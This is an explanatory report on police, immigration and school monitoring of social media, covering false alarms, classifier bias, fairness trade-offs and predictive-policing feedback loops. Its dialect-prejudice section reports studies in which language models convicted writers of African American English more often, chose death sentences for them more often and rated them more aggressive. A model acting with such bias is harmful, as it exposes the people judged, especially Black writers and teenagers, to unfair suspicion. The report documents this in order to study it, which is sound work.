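Most people would accept some pointless visits to prevent a massacre. Whether the visits are justified depends on how many it takes, which can be estimated.

The better system correctly flags nine posts per million. If, as before, one in 100 people who post a real threat would go on to attempt violence, police would have to scan about 11 million posts and check about 11,200 alerts to reach one person who would have attacked. If each check costs $500 in officers' time, the checks cost $5.6 million in total. If preventing an attack is worth $50 million, the checks are worth making as long as they stop at least one in nine of the attackers they reach.

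These figures are invented, but they show that critics can't settle the matter just by pointing out that 99 percent of alerts are false. When the harm is great enough and the checks are cheap, a precision under 1 percent may be acceptable. But with Schneier's 10 million false alarms per plot, the same checks would cost $5 billion, a hundred times the value of stopping the attack.

The $500 doesn't include the harm a visit does to the people visited. Armed officers at the door frighten a family, and sometimes a visit goes badly wrong. If the average harm to an innocent household were worth $5,000, the checks would cost more than $60 million, and the program would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every attacker it reached. A phone call to the school costs much less than a visit, so a department that starts with the mildest check can tolerate many more false alerts.

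The calculation also leaves out the other work officers could do in the time these checks take. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, counts this lost work among the main problems with predicting terrorism. Officers with time for 11,200 checks could start with people someone has already reported, a group that included 76 of the attackers in the Secret Service study.

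### What government screening found

The best public evidence on how often such monitoring finds real threats comes from American immigration screening. Unlike city police, immigration officials screen applicants, whom they can ask for their account names. But the task is similar, since both try to find a few dangerous people among many harmless ones by reading what they post.

After terrorists killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, a group of 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to expand its social media checks. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the department that handles applications for residence, refugee status and citizenship, began testing automated tools that month. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), a review by the department's inspector general, found that the agency had not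 defined what would count as success or set a benchmark for matching accounts to applicants. In the second pilot, which began in April 2016, applicants volunteered their user names, but the accounts the tool found did not always belong to them. Officers had to recheck the results by hand, and the agency concluded that manual review was better at finding accounts.

The department agreed to develop performance measures, and pointed out that neither government nor industry could do large-scale screening when the work began. The public version of the review redacts the number of accounts found, so readers can't calculate the screening's yield from it.

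The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some 'Extreme Vetting' of Muslims Before Trump* reported, from internal USCIS papers, that by November 2016 the agency had not denied anyone entry or legal status solely or mainly because of social media. In a small number of cases, posts had suggested lines of inquiry. The work employed 20 full-time staff and cost about $3 million a year. Staff time cost about $48.70 per refugee application, nearly triple the cost of an FBI name or fingerprint check, because people had to read the posts and judge whether they mattered. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the screening, noted that officers flagged only a few posts even though the agency considered its threshold for flagging low.

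A low yield could mean that there were few dangerous applicants to find, but the screening also had poor recall, according to the agency's December 2016 briefing for the incoming Trump administration, which the Brennan Center (2025) quotes in a letter opposing a new round of collection. In three of four refugee pilots, the accounts gave no clear link to a national security concern, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as potential threats. Better software for reading posts would not have fixed this if those applicants had posted nothing incriminating. The fourth pilot turned up no derogatory information about anyone.

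Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2021 the National Counterterrorism Center reported that using applicants' account names had "very little impact" on the accuracy of its screening. Emails in the Knight Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles* show that an intelligence official worried advocacy groups would take this to mean the names were useless. Officials then discussed rewording the finding. In April 2021 the White House budget office rejected a plan to collect account names on immigration forms, partly because Homeland Security had not shown that they were of practical use.

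These findings mostly predate large language models, which could now do much of the reading that made the 2016 program expensive. The models help less with confirming that an account belongs to the applicant, which USCIS (2025) still described as a "labor-intensive step" in November 2025. The agency was again proposing to collect account names, this time from about 3.47 million people a year. In February 2026, *How USCIS Aims to Expand Social Media Surveillance of Immigrants* (Malleck, 2026) described the plan as a new rule.

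At that scale, errors on single posts pile up, because each applicant has many posts. Suppose that each has 500 and that the software wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000:

Chance that a harmless applicant has at least one wrong flag = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent

That would be about 1.4 million people a year. The true number would be lower if the software repeatedly made mistakes about the same people, such as those who write in slang or in a language it handles badly. The Brennan Center wrote in October 2025 that the department had offered the public a few success stories but no systematic evidence that the screening works.

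## How posts by young people and minorities are misread

Classifiers wrongly flag posts by some groups more often than posts by others. They flag posts that resemble the threats in their training data, and the everyday speech of some communities resembles those threats more closely. Most of the evidence concerns Black Americans and teenagers.

### How a harmless post comes to look like a threat

An alert leaves out most of what a post's intended readers knew. Danny's teammates knew him and knew about Friday's game, but the analyst had only two sentences to go on. She could guess the rest from what such words usually mean, or from what she assumes about people who write that way, and either can mislead her.

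| Kind of language | Post | Possible misreading | What the writer meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | "I saw his ass yesterday" | Hostility | I saw him yesterday |
| Slang | "Kayla bodied everyone at the talent show" | A killing | Kayla was the best performer |
| Lyrics | "Caught him slipping, now he's on the news" | A confession | A line from a new song, without quotation marks |
| Joke | "GIMME A BETTER GRADE OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL" | A planned school shooting | A joke in an email draft he deleted |
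| Grief | "#FreeDaDommmmm" | Loyalty to a gang | Sadness about a friend in jail |
| Bravado | A photo of someone holding a pistol by its long magazine | Preparation for a shooting | Showing off a status symbol |
| Emoji | "Coach's playlist" and a bomb | A bomb threat | The music is very good |
| Reclaimed slur | "We fought hard for queer rights" | Hatred of gay people | Pride |
| Religious phrase | "Allahu akbar, I passed!" | Jihadist sympathies | Thanks to God for an exam result |
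| Political phrase | "Tuesday we burn this government down" | Arson or a riot | Tuesday is election day |

The examples of slang, lyrics, emoji, religion and politics are invented. The dialect phrase and the sentence about queer rights are researchers' examples. The joke, the hashtag and photographs like the one described come from real young people. The photograph is the hardest to judge, because a teenager with a pistol may be in danger or a danger to others even if he is only showing off.

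A current language model would probably interpret "bodied" correctly. The lyric, the email and the photograph are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on facts outside the post, such as whether the song exists.

### Dialect in early hate-speech classifiers

The best evidence on dialect comes from studies of classifiers that detect hate speech and offensive language. Police threat detection is a different task, but its trained classifiers learn the same way. Most of the studies concern African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans and some other people use.

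In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of phrases on Perspective, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a text is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, scored 95 percent.

They then looked for the cause in two large collections of tweets labeled by paid workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned which words are common in neighborhoods of different racial makeup. In both collections, workers were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. Classifiers trained on each collection showed the same pattern.

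| Training data | Harmless tweets flagged, African American English | Harmless tweets flagged, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets, flagged as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets, flagged as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent. Judging by the published rates, workers had labeled more than nine in ten of those test tweets offensive, so a classifier that called almost all of them offensive would usually match the labels. A vendor that reported only accuracy by dialect could truthfully claim that its product worked better for Black users.

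To test whether tweets in African American English really were more offensive, as the earlier workers had judged, Sap and colleagues asked new workers, three quarters of them white, about 1,351 tweets. Without any information about dialect, workers said in 42.5 percent of answers that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. When the instructions mentioned the dialect, the figure fell to 33.1 percent. So the original labels partly reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect, though workers still said a tweet could offend in about a third of answers.

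Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. One classifier labeled 17 percent of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of the second group's. The classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often in nearly every comparison.

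Those tweets had no labels, so the higher rates could have come from a real difference in swearing. The word "bitch", for example, appeared in 1.7 percent of the first group's tweets and 0.5 percent of the second's. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared only tweets that contained the same word. The gap shrank in most cases but persisted.

Hiring Black workers to do the labeling may not fix the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that labelers' race made no difference to how they rated posts in African American English, while those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate such posts as more toxic. Changing the training method has helped more. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic language while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. It flagged far fewer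 harmless tweets in African American English and was only slightly worse at detecting toxic language.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models make fewer mistakes about what words mean, but they can still make judgments about the writer. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve versions of five models, up to GPT-4, using a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. In one version of the test, a model received either a tweet in African American English, such as one about bad dreams that "be feelin too real", or a standard English version of it, with no mention of race.

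In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime based only on something the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In another, the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

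An analyst using a language model has to decide from a short text whether the stranger who wrote it is dangerous. That is uncomfortably close to deciding a case on the text alone, which no court does.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that larger models were better at processing African American English but no less prejudiced against its speakers. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make models polite and helpful, improved what the models wrote when asked directly about Black people, but it did not clearly change how they judged the dialect. So a threat detector that understands the dialect better may still be unfair to its speakers.

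Newer models show the same pattern. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning to three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including aggression. The researchers measured the gap between the dialects as follows:

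d = average difference between the paired scores / standard deviation of those differences

A d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated each tweet alone, most gaps were small to medium, but all three models rated the standard English versions as clearly more articulate, with a d of about 0.6 to 0.7. When the models saw both versions side by side, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This increase matters for police software that ranks alerts by urgency, because ranking involves comparing posts.

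Naming the dialect made human labelers more lenient in the 2019 experiment, but it widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained LLaMA to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this narrowed some gaps but widened others, including the one for aggression, which is probably the trait that matters most to police.

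Language models may misread posts in African American English partly because they are trained on so little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections. Automated filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate share of it before training.

### Reclaimed slurs and other languages

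A reclaimed slur is a word that once only insulted a group but that its members now also use among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for content moderation. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, against women, gay men or Black people. At least five members of the group targeted by the slur had judged each post.

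The systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance. They did worst on the n-word, where the best score was 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, as a careful police department might. The definitions improved four of the systems and made two worse, while the other two had no instructions to change. One of the four, ShieldGemma, improved only because it became more lenient toward all posts, including hateful ones.

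Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the problem with slurs is one case of a general fault in moderation systems, which judge a message by its wording when they should judge what it does. As a result, they say, these systems both flag harmless people and miss harmful ones. The message "don't tell your mum about our chats" contains no alarming word, and it might come from an older brother planning a surprise or from an adult grooming a child.

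One study tested how well five openly available systems, from a word list to two recent moderation models, could tell hateful posts from harmless posts with similar wording in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. These improvements would do little for someone whose Arabic post thanking God is read by police software.

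None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably interpret many of the posts better.

### When locals and outsiders read the same posts

People misread posts too. Blandfort and colleagues, including the social work researchers Desmond Patton and William Frey, had social work students and local experts label the 1,851 Chicago tweets used to test the team's classifiers. The experts were Black and Latino men and women who worked with violence prevention programs and lived in the neighborhoods the tweets came from. Two students and two experts read each tweet, and another reader broke ties between the students.

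| Label | At least one reader chose it | Most readers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 457 | 185 |
| Loss | 397 | 308 |
| Substance use | 365 | 268 |

Readers mostly agreed about grief and drugs, but about 60 percent of the tweets that at least one reader found aggressive did not seem aggressive to most of the others. A police unit that acts whenever one officer sees a threat would therefore act more than twice as often as one that acts only when a majority of officers see one.

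The gun photographs show how such disagreements arise. The team's computer scientists were slightly confused to see young people holding pistols by an extended magazine, a long clip that holds extra bullets. They later learned that the magazine is a status symbol in this community and that people hold the gun that way to display it.

Readers can agree closely and still misread a tweet. In the larger collection that Chang and colleagues used, two readers who labeled the same tweets agreed almost perfectly about aggression, with a score of 0.94. Local experts later reread the 329 tweets labeled as aggressive for *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019). They now judged 39 of them, or 12 percent, not aggressive. In another 55, about one in six, they had inferred the aggression from context and could not point to any words in the tweet that showed it.

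Patton and colleagues developed a routine to help outsiders read such posts. The reader finds out what happened before the post, such as a death or a quarrel, then who wrote it and whom it names. The reader next examines the replies and the tone, checks for jokes, irony and rap lyrics, and looks for the point where a friendly conversation turned hostile. The method is sensible, but it takes far longer than the half minute an analyst with a full queue can spare.

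Teenagers also have reasons to sound more dangerous than they are. The sociologist Forrest Stuart, who spent time with young rappers on Chicago's South Side for *Ballad of the Bullet* (2020), describes how they exaggerated or invented violence in their music and posts because a violent reputation attracted an audience. That audience included rivals, so the reputation could also make a rapper a target. A false boast can therefore still be a reason for an outreach worker to call the person who posted it.

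### What school software finds

School monitoring offers the best public evidence on how software interprets what minors write. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that one vendor, Gaggle, tracks about six million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts. Unlike police monitoring, Gaggle mostly scans private writing. It covers what students type or search on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices while they are logged in to a school account. Other products, such as Social Sentinel, have searched public social media for schools.

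When Gaggle's algorithm detects possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a company employee, who decides whether to alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and it may contact the police in the rare cases when nobody answers.

In Vancouver, Washington, alerts from Gaggle involved nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10 percent of the district's enrollment. At the district's arts school, about one in four students were flagged, perhaps because they write more fiction. One girl had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

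Most districts do not publish the share of alerts that are false. The Associated Press obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months, and that school officials had judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

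Gaggle's precision of a little over one third is far higher than a search of everyone's public posts for murder plots could reach, because Gaggle looks for much more common problems and its employees remove some false alarms before the school sees them. The figure combines suicide, nudity and threats, so it does not show how many of the threats were real. Nobody knows how many students in danger wrote things that Gaggle missed.

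Some alerts identified students who needed help. Officials in Lawrence say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counselor told reporters that families often did not know their child was struggling until the school called them about an alert. In another Washington district, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking realized that staff were reading the alerts and used Gaggle to ask them for help.

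In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations of students for mental health evaluations. Some of those evaluations may have saved a life, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember them as traumatic. In Vancouver, alerts may have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such software measurably reduces suicide or violence.

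A false alarm about suicide often leads to an awkward talk with a counselor, which may be an acceptable tradeoff. But the same software also reports threats, and a false alarm about a threat can bring in the police.

Nine current and former students are suing the Lawrence district over the monitoring, which they say violated their privacy and press freedom. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for delaying the release of public records. That ruling did not decide whether the monitoring was lawful, and a jury trial is set for January 2027.

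### Arrested or suspended over a joke

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. According to her mother, friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the message, and officers arrested her that morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her from them until the next day. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

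The girl's remark was offensive and named a group and a day, but like Danny's post, it doesn't look like a plan when read with what came before it. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which is meant to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left the school little room to talk with her privately first.

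In Florida, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. No police department had been monitoring her, but Snapchat's detection software picked up the comment and the company told the FBI. Police arrested her on school grounds within hours.

The third case is the email in the table. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026), a column critical of school monitoring, describes an Arizona student who used his school laptop at home to draft an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed several jokes, read the one about shooting up the school aloud to his mother, and deleted them all, but the software had already captured them. Within an hour the principal called his mother, who explained that it was a joke. The school suspended him despite his spotless record. The family's lawsuit is pending in state court.

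Schools and police acted within hours in all three cases. Speed matters when a threat is real, but reading the earlier messages in the Tennessee chat would have taken a minute or two. The Arizona student had not sent his joke to anyone, so it could not have frightened anybody.

### Reading posts as well as a local teenager

A model that interpreted posts as well as a teenager from the author's school or neighborhood would not flag Danny's post, the essay about mental health or the weather reports that police software collected in Corvallis. It could also flag harmful posts that contain no violent words, such as one in which an adult asks a child to keep a secret. This would be a large improvement, and current models could probably achieve some of it.

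The local teenager's skill, however, depends on knowing things about people, such as who died last month and who is dating whom. To interpret the 55 Chicago tweets whose aggression was not visible in the words, the model would need the author's earlier posts, his friends' posts and news of recent shootings. A department could therefore reduce its mistakes about Danny only by collecting more information about him and everyone he knows.

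Local people also don't all read a post the same way, so a model has no single local reading to learn. The Chicago experts disputed labels that earlier readers had agreed on, and a teenager from a rival crew might read a boast quite differently from the author's cousin. Where locals disagree, a model could estimate the split, for example that seven in ten would call a post a joke. Someone must still decide whether the other three are enough reason for police to visit the author.

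Hofmann and colleagues' tests of larger models show that understanding a dialect does not remove prejudice against its speakers. A model might interpret every word of a tweet correctly and still rate its author as more aggressive because of the dialect. Developers would have to test for this prejudice separately, with pairs of posts that differ only in dialect.

Correctly interpreting a post might not prevent punishment. The Arizona student's mother had heard the joke as he wrote it and explained it to the principal, who suspended him anyway. If a school's rule treats every threatening sentence alike, a better model could explain the joke more clearly but would do little to prevent the suspension.

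## What a fair system would have to equalise

A police department whose software misreads some groups' posts more often than others' will probably promise to make it fair, but "fair" could mean any of three standards.

| Standard | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false-positive rates | The software is as likely to flag a harmless person in one group as in the other | P(flag given harmless, group 1) = P(flag given harmless, group 2) |
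| Equal precision | A flag is as likely to be right in one group as in the other | P(threat given flag, group 1) = P(threat given flag, group 2) |
| Equal watching | Police are as likely to collect the posts of someone in one group as in the other | P(watched given group 1) = P(watched given group 2) |

P stands for probability. A vendor can measure precision and false-positive rates on posts it already has. Equal watching depends on how it got them, which matters just as much to a harmless person:

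Chance that the software flags a harmless person = chance that police watch the person × false-positive rate

Suppose police collect the posts of 60 percent of the teenagers on one side of town and 20 percent on the other, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless teenagers whose posts it reads on each side. A test of the software would find the same rate of false flags on both sides, but a harmless teenager on the first side is three times as likely to be flagged, at 0.6 percent against 0.2 percent.

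### Why equal precision and equal false-positive rates conflict

Suppose police watch everyone in two groups of 100,000 people. The software has 50 percent precision and 80 percent recall for both groups. According to police records, 2 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second have posted a real threat.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded threat | 2,000 | 1,000 |
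| Correct flags (recall 80%) | 1,600 | 800 |
| Wrong flags (precision 50%) | 1,600 | 800 |
| Harmless people | 98,000 | 99,000 |
| False-positive rate | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The software flags harmless members of the first group about twice as often, although its alerts are equally reliable for both groups. At 50 percent precision, there is one wrong flag for every correct one. The first group has twice as many recorded threats, so it gets twice as many wrong flags, spread over about the same number of harmless people.

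Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule, in which p is the base rate:

False-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Multiplying p by recall gives the share of the group that the software flags correctly. Multiplying that by (1 − precision)/precision gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of harmless people who are flagged. For the first group this is 0.02/0.98 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent.

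If p differs between two groups, an imperfect system cannot have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate for both. The department has to let one of them differ. With the second group's figures held at 50 percent precision, 80 percent recall and a 0.8 percent false-positive rate, it has these options for the first group:

| What differs between the groups | Precision, first group | Recall, first group | False-positive rate, first group |
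|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 50% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Recall | 50% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Precision | 67% | 80% | 0.8% |

Letting recall differ means missing about 1,200 of the first group's 2,000 recorded threats, and the people threatened may well belong to that group. If the software reads both groups' posts equally well, precision will differ instead. Chouldechova thinks allowing this may be the best choice in at least some cases. But an alert about someone in the second group is then less likely to be right, and officers who don't know this will trust it too much.

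This conflict explains a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk scores were correct about equally often for both races. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, high-risk scores that were correct equally often for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

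A better program would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They required a score to mean the same thing in both groups, and the groups to have equal average scores among harmless people and among people who are not harmless. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof covers judgments by people as well as by software.

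### When the recorded rates are wrong

The arithmetic relies on the recorded rates of 2 and 1 percent, but police records contain only the crimes that police learned about. Chouldechova warns that American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch one group's offenders more often, a fairness test based on arrests can mislead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls arrest a biased and therefore flawed measure of reoffending. It considers racial bias in arrests a likely source of the bias it finds in the COMPAS data, though it does not regard its evidence as conclusive.

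Whether a post is recorded as a threat usually depends on how somebody reads it. Suppose half of the first group's 2,000 recorded threats are jokes and lyrics that readers misunderstood, so the true rate is 1 percent in both groups. The software learned from the same readers' judgments and flags the misread posts as often as the real threats. Of its 3,200 flags in the first group, 800 are right and 2,400 are wrong. The true precision is 25 percent, and the true false-positive rate is 2.4 percent, three times the second group's. An audit that used the same records would still report a precision of 50 percent for both groups.

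If the groups' true base rates are equal, the arithmetic doesn't force the department to treat them differently. A department that blames its unequal error rates on the conflict between fairness standards should first show that its recorded rates are accurate.

### How records and patrols reinforce each other

Police records can also become less accurate as police act on them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, showed how, using drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measures drug use without relying on the police. They combined the survey with a simulated population matching the city's residents, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in other areas.

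Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would occur, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. In a segregated city the locations of past arrests partly reflect race, so the algorithm can produce this disparity without any data on race. PredPol has answered such criticism by saying that its algorithm uses no such data (The Markup, 2021).

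This creates a feedback loop in which police attention produces records that are then used to justify more attention to the same people or places. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted areas.

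Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. The second reply is stronger. Still, the 20 percent figure was an assumption, and no officers acted on these forecasts.

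*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the neighbourhood it stands for and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A sensible department would split its patrols almost evenly, but in the long run this one sends the officer only to B. Even if the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

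Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. In one of the study's Oakland comparisons, the area with more crime should have received 61 percent of patrols, but it received all of them when the records contained only crimes that officers had found. If reports counted for half, the study's formula gives about 66 percent.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90 percent of their days in A, the department should discard 90 percent of the incidents its officers find there, and 10 percent of those they find in B. In simulations, this divided patrols between the neighborhoods almost correctly. But Ensign and colleagues assume that officers' records and residents' reports both reflect the true crime rate in every neighborhood, and they acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven.

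The same thing could happen with posts. An analyst who watches Danny's account because of one alert will see his next joke too, and a second alert will make the first look justified. If the department trains its classifier on her decisions, the software will learn to flag people who write like Danny. Threats in posts are more like drug crime than burglary, because burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police, while a post may go unreported unless officers look for it. The strength of this effect is unknown. In 2020, Borradaile and Burkhardt noted that nobody had studied how social media data affect the decisions of predictive policing systems.

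### A simulation of Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting on January 1, 2019. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two hot-spot maps of the kind Gerber used as his baseline in Chicago, one based on a month of crimes and the other on at least a year. They tested each method with 40 and with 400 officers, on all crimes and on aggravated assaults alone, and with and without residents' reports, making eight settings in all. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance.

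PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighborhoods in five settings when measured by each neighborhood's share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. So the older maps, which many departments would use instead, were generally less accurate and less fair.

PredPol's distribution of police across neighborhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the map covering a longer period. By the last day, the longer-period map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tested the software for a few weeks might therefore choose a system that would later do worse.

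The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data covered. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol sent police increasingly to Black neighborhoods. With all crimes, its patrols shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings, although Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The Oakland result therefore doesn't show which group a system will over-police in another city.

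The simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, used the same reporting rate for every neighborhood and assumed that patrols deter nobody. It therefore shows how the methods change a set of records over time, but it cannot detect bias already in those records.

### Who gets into the data

Feedback starts from the data a department has, which for social media depends first on the platform. According to surveys that Borradaile and Burkhardt cite, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 used Twitter, compared with 14 percent of those over 50. About half of Hispanic adults used WhatsApp, compared with 14 percent of white adults. The figures are several years old, but a tool that reads only one platform will still monitor some age and ethnic groups more than others. The vendor may not control which platforms its tool can read. DigitalStakeout, the software used in Corvallis,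 collected tweets steadily but posts from other sites only intermittently, and Facebook cut off monitoring vendors in spring 2017.

Location tags narrow the group further. In 2013 fewer than 1 percent of tweets carried one. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (Huang and Carley, 2019), which covered more than 40 billion tweets from 20 million users, found that fewer than 3 percent of users who wrote in Korean tagged their location, compared with more than 40 percent of those who wrote in Indonesian. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) found that location-tagged tweets from the New York area over-represented Manhattan and under-represented Brooklyn, which has more people. Police who search by location therefore see an unrepresentative sample of the people they police, as in Corvallis, where the users who tagged their location seemed less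 white than the town.

Keywords select people by subject and language. Another vendor, MediaSonar, encouraged police in Fresno, California, to track #BlackLivesMatter, which selects people by political cause. DigitalStakeout's drug words were all English. About 99 percent of the tweets they flagged were in English, compared with 96 percent of local tweets. The effect was small in Corvallis, but it would be larger in a city where many people post in Spanish. An English list would spare Spanish speakers false alarms but also miss threats against them.

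These choices can make monitoring very unequal before a classifier processes any posts, and retraining the classifier would not change who is in the data.

### Human officers are biased too

Defenders of the software rightly point out that human officers also have biases. Lum and Isaac agree that analysts who assigned patrols by hand often produced discriminatory results. Chouldechova adds that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do.

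The best field test took place in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed its arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with twenty boxes to patrol. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a police analyst drew it on the others, and the officers did not know which. The racial and ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime there was also higher.

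This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that either was fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether arrests were already biased. The algorithm used only reported burglaries and car crimes, and the researchers warn that the result could change with data on discretionary arrests or with personal information, which social media monitoring uses a great deal of.

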